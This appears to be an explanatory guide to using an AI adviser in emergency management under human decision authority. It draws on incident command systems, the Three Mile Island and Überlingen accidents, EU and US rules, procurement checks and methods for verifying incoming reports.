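# Using an AI adviser in emergency response under human authority: procedures, reversible actions and known failures

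## How governments and companies organise a crisis response

An AI adviser in emergency response is an AI system that analyses reports, prepares options and drafts messages for the people managing an emergency. It cannot itself order or carry out any consequential action. An emergency, or crisis, is an event that causes or threatens serious harm and needs arrangements beyond normal work, such as a flood, a wildfire, a disease outbreak or a failure of the computers a hospital depends on. Named people hold decision authority throughout, meaning the recognised power to order an action and the duty to answer for it.

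Large language models are the AI systems best suited to this advisory work. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. In an emergency, it can attempt reading and writing tasks such as summarising reports, translating, comparing conflicting accounts, listing options with their drawbacks and drafting messages. Its output on any of these tasks can be wrong even when it reads fluently.

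An AI adviser joins an organisation that already has its own division of labour, meetings and paperwork. Fire services, governments and companies developed these arrangements over roughly fifty years, often because an earlier response had gone badly.

### The Incident Command System

In the United States, every level of government uses the Incident Command System (ICS), as do many charities and private firms. The *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) textbook for people training for incident response posts, traces the system to the 1970s, when local, state and federal agencies created FIRESCOPE, a joint firefighting programme for California. (Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter on computer outages, dates it to 1968.) In 1982 the agencies widened the guidance to cover all kinds of hazard. The federal government later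 made ICS part of a larger framework, the National Incident Management System. FEMA's *Course Introduction* dates that framework to 2004, with revisions in 2008 and 2017.

The designers studied incident reports and military organisations and listed the jobs that somebody has to do in any response. The top job is incident commander, the named person who directs the response and answers for its decisions. The official who heads the responsible agency sets the overall objectives, and the commander turns them into detailed objectives and a strategy. Where several agencies have legal responsibility for the same incident, each sends a representative to a unified command, which agrees on one set of objectives while every agency keeps its own authority and accountability. FEMA notes that on a large incident the commander manages the responding organisation and leaves managing the incident itself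 to others.

Four sections work beneath the commander.

- **Operations** directs the crews and equipment in the field and decides how to use them to meet the objectives.
- **Planning** collects and evaluates information, tracks the status of resources, runs the planning meetings, writes the incident action plan and keeps the documents.
- **Logistics** supplies the responders with transport, food, radios, fuel and medical care. It serves responders only; help for the affected public falls to operations.
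- **Finance and administration** records hours worked, manages contracts and claims, and tracks the cost.

Some incidents also need an intelligence and investigations function, for instance after a terrorist attack or when epidemiologists are tracing the source of a disease. A few officers, including a public information officer and a safety officer, report directly to the commander.

The commander carries out any function not delegated to someone else, so one person may do everything on a small incident, and the organisation grows only as the work does. This rule ensures that someone is responsible for every task, but a commander who is slow to delegate can end up doing the planning section's work without realising it. The commander can also delegate only part of a function. In FEMA's example, the commander lets others approve routine supply orders but keeps approval of those that are expensive,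 involve outside agencies or could have political consequences. Emergency managers were already sorting requests by their possible consequences before the use of AI was considered.

ICS also limits the span of control, which is the number of people who report to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management*, a page of its online training, gives five subordinates per supervisor as the best ratio and three to seven as the normal range, but notes that real incidents often need something quite different. If a commander supervises five people, each of them supervises five more, and each of those supervises another five, the bottom level has 125 people and no one receives reports from more than five. However, a report from the field then passes through two intermediaries before it reaches the commander, and each of them will probably shorten it.

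The last element is the operational period, the time, commonly 12 to 24 hours, for which the commander approves one plan. The commander and senior staff first review the objectives. Operations works out tactics at one meeting, and at a second meeting, the sections decide whether they can staff and supply those tactics. Planning then writes the incident action plan, supervisors brief their crews on it, and the crews carry it out while the staff assess progress and begin preparing the next period's plan. Standard forms accompany each step, including forms for the objectives and the incident's status, and an activity log. Field crews therefore work from a plan that stays fixed for some hours, while a separate group has time to plan for the next day.

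### The British tiers and COBR

The UK government set out its current crisis response arrangements in the *Amber Book* (April 2025), the first full rewrite of guidance that dates from 2010. The governing principle is subsidiarity, which means that people take decisions at the lowest appropriate level and coordinate at the highest necessary one.

Local organisations handle most emergencies. Police, fire and ambulance services, local councils and health bodies carry the main legal duties under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and utilities and transport companies have lesser duties to cooperate and share information. A strategic coordinating group brings these organisations together, and central government normally attaches a liaison officer to it.

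If an emergency affects several sectors, or one sector severely, a lead government department coordinates the national response. This is usually the department with the relevant policy and expertise, so the Treasury leads on a disruption to critical financial services. The lead can change as the emergency changes. For example, the environment department leads the response to a serious flood, and the department for local government then leads the recovery.

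The highest tier is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The UK government lists indicative thresholds for it: national consequences, effects that cascade across sectors, demands beyond the lead department's capacity, or an event very different from what planners had assumed. Intense parliamentary, media and public interest is another, so an emergency can move up the tiers because of how people see it as well as the harm it does. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The guidance is that, when in doubt, it is generally better to activate COBR and stand it down later. Local responders continue to manage local matters after central government becomes involved.

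COBR is a British government committee that grew out of a review of emergency machinery after the 1972 miners' strike, according to *COBR (COBRA)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. It has no fixed membership. Ministers, officials and outside experts attend according to the subject, and the ministers' decisions bind the whole government. The Prime Minister or another minister acts as lead minister and usually chairs it. Officials can also meet without ministers. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, chaired COBR until politicians could get there.

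Ministers hold decision-making authority and answer to Parliament for it. Civil servants advise, develop options and implement what ministers decide, although the law also lets officials exercise ministers' powers on their behalf. The senior official in a COBR response is called the crisis senior responsible owner. This person is the lead minister's principal adviser, coordinates the response, and may take interim decisions until ministers next meet. The same official can therefore both advise and decide, which works because everyone knows who that official is and who they answer to.

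The committee's secretariat always has three cells. The situation cell gathers data from departments and maintains a shared picture of the situation. The policy cell identifies issues, advises on them, takes the minutes and sends back questions that a lower level should settle. The operations cell manages the timetable, shifts, rooms and records. Papers for ministers must be concise, set out benefits, disadvantages and risks, and make clear what ministers have to decide. The secretariat can refuse a paper that falls short or attach its own covering note. A separate expert group provides scientific advice.

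The UK government also publishes an indicative timetable for a response from its second day onward. If the secretariat met at 8 a.m., to take an illustrative starting time, departments would send in their information by 9, the situation cell would issue the shared picture at 10, and officials would meet at 11. A second round of information would arrive by 1 p.m., the revised picture would go out at 2, and ministers would meet at 3. The ministers would then be using information that departments had reported at least two hours earlier, and that local responders may have collected well before that. This delay hardly matters in a slow flood but could matter a good deal in a fast-moving attack. The government accepts that the timetable may need adjusting and that participants must be ready to report at short notice.

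People who have worked under the system disagree about how much of it is useful. The Institute for Government quotes George Eustice, a junior minister during the floods of 2014, who found that COBR was effective at getting slow authorities to act. Charles Clarke, home secretary at the time of the London bombings of July 2005, warned that its meetings could take up the energies of the key operational people, and Andy Hayman, a former senior officer in the Metropolitan Police, did not want his staff "running around servicing meetings but… not actually achieving anything". This is all testimony from participants, and nobody measured the effects. Still, the complaint is specific and comes from both a minister and the police, and the problem is real because each round of reporting takes time from the people who have something to report.

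### Incident roles in software companies

A software company's emergency is usually an outage, and engineers deliberately modelled their response on the Incident Command System (ICS), on a smaller scale. According to the biography accompanying his *Incident Command for IT*, Brent Chapman, a former air search-and-rescue pilot and incident commander, persuaded Google's managers to standardise their practice and created the company's system.

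Google uses three main roles. The incident commander coordinates the response and holds every role not yet delegated, as in ICS. The operations lead works on the fault. The communications lead updates colleagues and customers and handles their questions. Whoever declares the incident is normally the commander until somebody else takes over.

Other firms add a scribe, who documents the incident and the response to it, according to Atlassian's *Incident response roles in Opsgenie*. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* allows the commander's deputy to double as scribe in a small incident. PagerDuty makes the commander the single source of truth about what is happening and what will happen next, whereas Google's *Managing Incidents* puts the authoritative account of events in a document that several people can edit at once, and makes keeping it up to date the commander's most important responsibility.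 It also advises against keeping that document in software that the team may be trying to repair.

Google's account of one outage shows how these roles work and what happens without them. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time one Thursday, an engineer in London was alerted that customers could no longer create new clusters, the groups of machines on which they run their software. She declared an incident at 7:06, which made her its commander, but then joined the technical search herself. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel. They had found neither a cause nor a remedy, and several had been following their own theories without telling each other. She handed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle, who made her operations lead, gave internal communications to someone else and asked for more experts. The team later moved detailed debugging into a shared document, which left the chat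 channel free for decisions.

At 9:56 the team had a plausible cause, a corrupted file on an outside company's servers, and the new commander assigned people to two possible remedies. The theory was partly wrong, because the failing machines were fetching a copy of the file that Google itself had stored. Nobody realised this until 11:29, when the team was well into rebuilding its software to avoid the outside company. Engineers deleted the bad copy at 11:59, and the errors had stopped by 12:11.

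Google faults the first commander for not setting up a formal structure and says more generally that managed incidents end sooner, but it gives no figures. In the cluster outage, the formal structure arrived together with more people and more expertise, so it is unclear how much the structure contributed. A second case, in which Google never declared an incident, also suggests that a formal structure helps. In May 2017 a developer noticed that the company's voice assistant was requesting a file far too often. The teams handled the problem as an ordinary bug for almost two weeks, the device and server teams misunderstood each other, and over the weekend of 3 June users lost half their requests. Google chose both cases to teach this lesson, so they can be expected to support it.

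### Three Mile Island and the control-room procedure

The engineers in the cluster outage lost an hour and a half to a wrong diagnosis, which frustrated some customers. In a nuclear plant, the same kind of mistake can destroy the reactor. Operators there rely on emergency operating procedures, which are sequences of checks and actions written in advance. Typically, a senior operator reads out each step, and a colleague at the control panel performs it and reports the result. The page lists the expected response to each step and, beside it, what to do if that response does not occur.

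Before 1979, operators using most of these procedures first had to diagnose the accident, such as a broken coolant pipe or a ruptured steam line, and then take out the procedure for it. Every later step depended on the diagnosis being correct.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within seconds, pressure in the cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, as it should have, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

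The operators had no instrument that measured the water level around the reactor core. They inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that keeps the water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve at the top of that tank had stuck open, so pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level in the tank rose even though the plant was losing water. The operators' training had taught them to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, because a completely full one can no longer absorb changes in pressure. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were supplying water the core needed.

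The low pressure did not fit the operators' picture of the fault and should have made them doubt it, but more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes made it harder to see which readings mattered. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor looked at the readings afresh and somebody closed a backup valve. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted, though the plant released little radiation. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, and it laid much of the blame on their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Operators at another American plant had made the same error with the same kind of valve eighteen months before, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

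The industry then rewrote its procedures so that the first steps depend on symptoms, meaning readings the operators can see, whatever their cause. The new procedures protect a few safety functions: stopping the nuclear reaction, keeping the core cool, removing heat, keeping enough water in the system and keeping the containment building sound. In a simplified example, an operator following a diagnosis-based procedure who believes the system is too full has a reason to reduce the emergency flow. Under a symptom-based procedure, the operator may reduce it only when several conditions hold together, including that the cooling water is safely below its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island the water was boiling, so operators following this rule would have kept the pumps running even though everyone in the room had the wrong explanation.

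Once the safety functions are stable, operators still have to find the fault, such as a broken pipe or a stuck valve, because the emergency cannot end until they do. Many plants keep separate procedures for particular accidents for this purpose. Meanwhile, somebody keeps checking the safety functions, and a bad reading takes priority over the diagnosis. The method's weaknesses are that it needs accurate instruments and that engineers must work out in advance which readings matter. The second requirement is feasible for a reactor but much less so for a riot or a new virus.

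After the accident, American regulators also required plants to have a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who helps the shift supervisor assess what is happening and does not operate the controls. The job exists because people who are busy working the panel find it hard to question their own explanation of events.

### What the systems share

All four give authority to a named person or body, and the three that deal with unpredictable events also say who holds it by default. In ICS, a supervisor keeps any task they have not delegated. At Google, the person who declares the incident commands it. In Whitehall, the cabinet secretary acts as crisis senior responsible owner whenever it is unclear who should. These defaults settle who is in charge during the first hour, when nobody is otherwise sure.

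All four also keep analysis somewhat separate from command. ICS has a planning section, COBR has situation and policy cells, the software company has a scribe and investigators, and the control room has a technical advisor. The degree of separation varies widely, and in a small incident the analyst and the commander may be the same person. That can leave nobody coordinating the work, as happened during the London engineer's two hours in command, when she was searching for the fault herself.

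All of them also repeat a cycle of reports and decisions, which can take anywhere from seconds to a day. A control-room crew reports after every step. Google's responders talk continuously and write summaries as they go. COBR's model day has two rounds of information, and an ICS plan may last 24 hours. The UK government's *Little Amber Book* (2025), a summary of the longer guidance, puts a shared understanding of the situation first among COBR's priorities, ahead of setting objectives and taking urgent decisions. When time is short, however, a control-room crew has to act on the readings before anyone understands them.

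The larger difference is how much freedom the people in charge have. A reactor operator follows a script, because engineers have had years to study the machine. The UK government tells its officials to default to common sense where its guidance does not translate easily into urgent action. Ministers also weigh things that no instrument measures, such as whose livelihood to put at risk, and they answer to Parliament for the choice, whereas an engineer at a software company answers to an employer. An AI adviser's good performance in a company outage is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in COBR.

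Software firms have thought the most about which of these tasks to automate. Google's *Incident management guide* suggests automating the analysis of an outage's severity and location, the search for its root cause, and the suggestion of remedies. A wrong count of affected customers is fairly easy to check. But a confident but wrong statement of the cause makes contrary readings easy to dismiss, as the crew's own explanation did at Three Mile Island, and it comes from a source that looks independent of the responders.

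Official guidance has been slower to address the question, at least for attacks on computer systems. The standard advice on responding to such attacks comes from an American agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Alex Nelson, who works there, pointed out in May in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the 2025 edition of that advice does not presume that defenders use AI. It does not set out a role or limits for an AI adviser, so a security team that wants to use one will have to write its own.

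## Setting the adviser's role and limits before an emergency

An organisation has to decide in advance which tasks its AI adviser may do and who approves the results. Nobody has time to negotiate this during an emergency, and busy people tend to hand over whatever the software seems able to do. A general rule that humans decide is too vague. Under that rule, a dispatcher still does not know whether the software may reorder the queue of calls, and a press officer does not know what to do with a draft warning when the commander does not answer the phone.

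### Four functions and ten levels

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a way to make these choices. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a flood system might collect every river reading automatically but leave the choice of which streets to evacuate entirely to people.

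For choosing and acting, they used a scale of ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if a person approves.
6. It gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs people.
8. It acts, and informs people only if they ask.
9. It acts, and decides for itself whether to inform them.
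10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring people.

An AI adviser goes no higher than level 4 for anything consequential. Level 5, where the system waits for an answer before acting, may suit trivial actions such as filing a report in the right folder. At level 6 the system acts unless someone vetoes it, so a person who is too busy to answer has in effect agreed. A veto therefore gives the least protection in an emergency, when many people are too busy to answer and the organisation most needs that protection.

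The three researchers advised designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on the people involved, including their workload, awareness of events and possible loss of skills. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The researchers accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis where the machine is reliable, but wanted less automation of high-risk decisions. They made an exception for situations that leave a person no time to respond, such as a fault that requires a nuclear reactor to shut down at once.

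Their scheme predates large language models, which blur its line between analysing information and making a decision. If a model's summary leaves out the only report of a blocked bridge, the commander will choose among routes without knowing that one of them is closed. The software has only analysed information, but it has influenced the choice, so an agency cannot treat summarising as harmless just because it comes before the decision.

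An agency might apply the scheme to a riverside street that may flood. The software can gather gauge readings continuously, because the next reading will usually reveal a gap if one was missed. It can estimate when water will reach the houses, provided a hydrologist can see which readings it used. It can also set out two or three options with their drawbacks. But an evacuation may put frail people on the road at night, so the official with the legal power to order it makes the choice. After that, the software can draft the message and list the addresses, and police officers knock on the doors.

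The approver also needs enough time to check the work. Suppose the software drafts 40 replies to hospitals every hour and each takes three minutes to check carefully. Each hour's drafts would take two hours to check, so a single approver would have to skim, and the approval would provide little protection against mistakes. The agency would need either two approvers who did nothing else or far fewer drafts.

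### A sample table of tasks and authority

The table below applies this reasoning to eight tasks in a hypothetical county flood response. Its time limits are invented. A real agency would replace each post with a named person and a deputy.

| Task | What the adviser may do | Who approves | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming reports | Label and group them; delete none | Planning officer checks a sample every hour | 2 minutes per report | Clerk sorts them in order of arrival |
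| Set priority of emergency calls | Suggest a higher priority; never a lower one | Dispatch supervisor | 30 seconds | Call keeps the priority the dispatcher gave it |
| Summarise events for a briefing | Draft, with a source for every statement | Head of planning | 20 minutes before the briefing | Staff complete the standard status form |
| Prepare options | Set out at least two, with drawbacks | Incident commander chooses | 30 minutes | Staff use the written flood plan |
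| Order supplies | Fill in the order form | Head of logistics; commander for costly orders | 1 hour | Staff order by telephone |
| Warn the public | Draft from an agreed template | Public information officer checks; commander approves release | 5 minutes | Officer proposes the unaltered template |
| Order an evacuation | List addresses, routes and likely effects | Official with the legal power | Set by the commander | Official uses the written evacuation criteria |
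| Operate a floodgate | Report readings only | Gate operator | None for the adviser | Operator uses local manual controls |

When a time limit expires, the adviser's proposal lapses and the fallback takes effect. A lack of response never counts as approval. The split approval for supplies follows FEMA's example of partial delegation.

The entry for emergency calls is deliberately stricter about lowering a call's priority than about raising it. If the software wrongly lowers a priority, a caller may die waiting, and nobody may notice why. Wrongly raising one also does harm by making another caller wait longer, so the supervisor needs to see who would move down the queue before agreeing. This arrangement gives up some of the benefit a more accurate system could bring, but an agency could relax it later if its own records showed that the suggestions were good.

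### When a decision has to come in seconds

Requiring a person to decide can be dangerous when there are only seconds to act. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding another aircraft from a second workstation. His colleague was resting, and maintenance work had disabled part of the system that should have alerted him to the conflict. He noticed it late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the two aircraft collided.

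Both aircraft carried a collision warning device called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. When two aircraft come too close, their devices coordinate to give the crews opposite manoeuvres. Seven seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the instruction. The Tupolev's crew was already descending and continued to do so when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

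German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had followed his instruction instead of the device's warning. They also found that the rules and manuals on using the device were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and the device. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision warning even when a controller has told them to do something else, and that a controller who hears that a crew is responding to a warning must not try to change the aircraft's path.

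The device takes precedence because it has fresher information than a controller watching a radar screen, and because the two crews receive coordinated advice. If only one crew obeys, the escape manoeuvre can cause a collision. The Zurich controller could not see what the devices had advised, so he did not know that his instruction contradicted them.

The accident supports authorising some protections in advance, but it does little to support giving an AI adviser the power to act. TCAS measures a few quantities and can call only for a small set of vertical manoeuvres. Engineers can simulate large numbers of encounters before anyone relies on it, and in most aircraft a pilot still flies the manoeuvre. People decided to trust it years before the flight, when they had time to examine the evidence. The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island worked in the same way.

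A language model told to protect a town's water supply would have to judge which reports to believe, what counts as harm and which valves to close, so nobody could list beforehand everything it might do. An agency also shouldn't let such a model trigger an otherwise narrow protection. A siren that sounds whenever a model judges that a flood is likely still depends on open-ended judgement, which makes it much harder to test than one that sounds when a gauge passes a set height.

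Advance authorisation also helps when there are a few minutes to reach someone but nobody answers. Before an emergency, a commander can approve a rule that lets the gauge trigger the siren, accepting some false alarms. Nobody can write such a rule for an emergency that nobody foresaw, and people may die while responders wait for a decision. Despite this risk, keeping decisions with people seems justified while agencies have so little evidence of how language models perform in these situations, though better evidence could change that for particular tasks.

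Überlingen also shows the danger of a crew receiving instructions from two sources. An AI adviser should therefore send its recommendations to the commander or a section head, never directly to field crews.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise police, fire or medical services, or triage emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary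 competence, training and authority.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that suggests a new priority for a call would probably count as high-risk, while software that tidies a dispatcher's finished notes probably would not.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to the listed uses, including emergency calls, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agency buying a dispatch system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense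 to ask for the Article 14 features in the contract.

The US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services qualifies. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. They had a year to comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

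Under this memorandum, a system can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so a federal agency cannot avoid the duties by adding an approval step. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or private companies, so most American emergency managers fall outside it, but they could still use its requirements as a checklist. Neither the EU nor the federal rules specify who approves a particular draft or how long that person has, so an agency also needs its own table.

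A wrong command to a floodgate, pump or power line can cause physical damage. Engineers call the computers that control such equipment operational technology. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators to understand the risks of AI, establish that they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also said that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments.

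The agencies also recommended sending data from the control system to the AI without giving the AI a permanent route back in. In the sample table, the adviser would receive floodgate readings but have no connection through which it could move the gate. This is a stronger safeguard than instructing the adviser not to move the gate, because a model can misread an instruction and an attacker can try to override it.

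### What agencies can buy and what they want

An agency that has filled in its table still has to find a product that matches it. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) examined the American market for such products. They divided emergency management into 45 task areas and, between October 2025 and March 2026, looked for products through web searches, company databases, lists of conference exhibitors, language models and expert recommendations. From 1,892 candidates, they kept 1,179 products from 717 companies. They used language models to help gather details from public sources, and people checked a sample of the results. They did not test any product or observe how agencies use one, so their percentages describe what suppliers and public records disclose.

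The researchers found many products on sale, but these were unevenly spread across tasks. About 53 per cent serve the response to a disaster and only 12 per cent serve preparation for one. More than 40 per cent are general-purpose products not designed specifically for emergencies. Products for monitoring events are the most common, but most supply a single kind of information, such as weather or satellite images, which staff must combine with other information. Few products help several organisations work together or help an agency judge its own capacity, for instance whether it could evacuate 100,000 people in 12 hours.

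The most worrying finding for response planners is that about 78 per cent of the products need a continuous online connection. Another 11 per cent can tolerate short interruptions, and only 10 per cent work fully offline. A flood or storm can cut the connection just when the agency needs the product. The supplier's servers can also fail while the local network is working.

Other dependencies are easier to miss. Roughly one product in five is an add-on that works only with another product, and 62 per cent need technical work to connect them to existing systems. About 68 per cent of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help, although a few may offer it privately. Fewer than 1 per cent of the products are claimed to follow either of the two main standards for governing AI. More than a thousand products are already on sale, but Jensen and colleagues still regard it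 as an open question whether language models can support emergency management tasks effectively.

For *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 governments, charities, universities and other organisations. The participants suggested 40 uses for AI and most often chose those that would help them understand what was happening, such as forecasting a disaster's effects and combining information from many sources. Many also wanted help with grant applications, budgets and email.

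Some officials already use language models. One, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses them at night to research plans that he works on during the day. A state official reported that an internal model had cut the time needed to prepare a request for federal disaster aid from several days to hours. These are participants' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the faster documents were as good. The Markle Foundation, which started an initiative to promote responsible AI adoption in the field, funded both projects. People who attend workshops on AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

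Even so, the participants doubted the accuracy of current models and feared that inexperienced staff would miss mistakes. Some people were using chatbots through personal accounts because their employer had not approved one. Greenberg and Anderson propose that AI should support human judgement while public officials remain accountable for decisions. They describe a jurisdiction where an experienced planner checks a model's assessment of emergency plans.

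This principle is hard to apply in a very small office. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have no more than one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff at all. The person who asks the model for a draft may be the only one available to approve it. Such an agency could arrange for a duty officer in a neighbouring county to check urgent drafts by telephone. Otherwise it might limit the adviser to less urgent work, such as plans and grant forms, which the same person can reread the next day.

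### Checks before buying

Both projects include questions for buyers. A small agency does not have time to ask them all, but it can make the following checks without a technical department.

- **Match the product to a task.** Ask which row of the agency's own table it would serve, and what would improve as a result. If nobody can answer, there is no reason to buy it.
- **Disconnect it.** During the demonstration, turn off the internet connection and see what still works. Then ask what would happen if the connection failed for ten minutes, or for a day, and whether staff could carry on without the product.
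- **Find out what else it needs.** Ask for a written list of the other products, data and technical work it requires, and the full cost over three to five years. Most suppliers publish no prices.
- **Ask for evidence of performance.** The supplier should explain who designed its tests, how often the product misses something or raises a false alarm, and how it has performed in a real emergency. A customer of similar size can confirm whether the answers are realistic.
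- **Call the support line at night.** A promise of help at any hour is worth little if nobody answers at three in the morning.
- **Control changes to the model.** A supplier may replace the underlying language model during the contract, which can alter the product's accuracy and where it processes data. The contract should require notice and allow the agency to test the new version or leave.
- **Protect the agency's information.** Find the clause that states whether the supplier may train models on the agency's data, how long it keeps the data and whether its subcontractors must follow the same rules.
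- **Settle responsibility for errors.** Ask what the supplier would pay if its product gave bad advice and somebody acted on it.

Jensen and colleagues suggest asking for contract language that preserves the practitioner's judgement as the decision of record. This supports human authority, but a supplier could use it to argue that the official who approved the advice is solely to blame. The agency should therefore insist on a separate clause that holds the supplier responsible for defects in the product.

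The criteria Aspen Digital's participants mentioned most often suggest that buyers may overlook the second check. Performance came first and cost second, while reliability, which includes whether an agency could continue its work if the technology went down, came twelfth out of fourteen. Because 78 per cent of products need a continuous connection, it would be sensible to do this check first. It takes a few minutes, and a failure would rule out the product for any task without a workable fallback.

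An agency that decides not to buy an AI adviser still needs rules, because its staff can use free chatbots on their own phones. One page would be enough to begin with. It could name the approved tool and the permitted tasks, forbid staff from entering personal or confidential information, and require a named person to check any output before anyone acts on it.

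## Collecting, checking and summarising incoming reports

In the first hours of an emergency, reports arrive by telephone, radio, email, sensor and social media faster than anyone can read them, and many are wrong. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes early claims as often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory, and argues that automatic reports should show how much confidence each claim deserves. An AI adviser can read every message as it arrives. A commander who hears that a bridge has collapsed will also want to know who saw it and when, so the adviser has to preserve provenance, the record of where a statement came from, when, and who or what checked it.

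### From a raw report to a line in the briefing

An invented flood illustrates the steps. At 2:10 p.m. a woman phones to say the Station Road bridge has gone. Over the next 15 minutes, 30 people post the same news on social media, most of them with the same photograph. A driver emails to say the bridge is down. At 2:31 a police officer radios from the riverbank.

Staff first have to receive each report and keep it intact. The adviser transcribes calls, translates messages in other languages and gives each report a number and an arrival time. Ordinary software stores the original recording or text. A person checks that every channel is still working, because a monitoring tool that has stopped without warning looks the same as one with nothing to report.

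The adviser then checks for duplicates. It links the 30 posts to the telephone call but deletes nothing. If it groups two fires on the same street as one incident, the second fire may get no fire engine. Before closing any report in a group, a person should look for details that appear in only one of the reports, such as a van in the water.

The time and place of an event can be hard to establish. Someone describes the event after it happens, and the report arrives later still. A photograph may date from the last flood, and the county may have more than one Station Road. The adviser can list the possible places and search for earlier copies of the photograph, but the call-taker can often establish the place faster by asking the caller what she can see. If nobody can establish the place, the record should list it as unknown, because a plausible guess could send a crew to the wrong town.

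An agency could grade incoming reports with the Admiralty code, which intelligence staff in NATO countries use. It grades the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. The two grades are separate because a reliable officer may pass on a rumour and an unknown account may post a genuine video. The adviser can propose both grades from written rules, but a person has to confirm who the source is, since anyone can write a message that sounds like a police officer's.

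The agency then looks for independent confirmation. Thirty posts that share one photograph count as one report, and the driver may only be repeating them. The adviser can point out shared wording and images, but a person has to choose a source that could not have made the same mistake, such as a traffic camera or an officer who walks to the bridge. If lives may be at risk, the commander can send a crew before anyone has confirmed the report.

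The adviser can label each statement in a report as something a person saw, heard from someone else or concluded, and a person checks the label on anything that could change a decision. For example, an officer at a bridge radios that water is covering the road and that she cannot see the railings. Her report is an observation, but the bridge's collapse would be an inference, because the railings may be under water. Operators at Three Mile Island mistook an inference for an observation when they trusted an indicator light to show that a valve was closed.

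Finally, the adviser drafts the summary, and a planning officer compares it with the original reports. The entry might read:

> At 2:31 p.m., a police officer at Station Road bridge, north of town, reported that water was over the road and the railings were not visible. One caller reported a collapse at 2:10, but this has not been confirmed. An engineer is due at 3:15, and this entry is due for review by then.

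The humanitarian charity iMMAP has piloted a system that works in a similar order. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes how it scans sources, compares the evidence, generates alternative interpretations, assigns confidence levels and states its assumptions, with human analysts involved at critical stages. The paper reports that the system reduced cognitive overload and made judgements easier to trace, but gives no figures for either.

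### How many alerts are real

Agencies that receive thousands of reports may want the adviser to flag the urgent ones. Even an accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An agency receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 20 describe real emergencies. Its filter catches 19 of these (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,980, or about 100. Staff therefore see about 119 flags, of which only 16 per cent are right.

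Suppose the agency adds a second, independent check that passes 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 17 correct flags and five false ones remain, so 77 per cent of the flags are now correct. However, three of the day's 20 emergencies are missing from the list, because the first filter missed one and the second check removed about two more.

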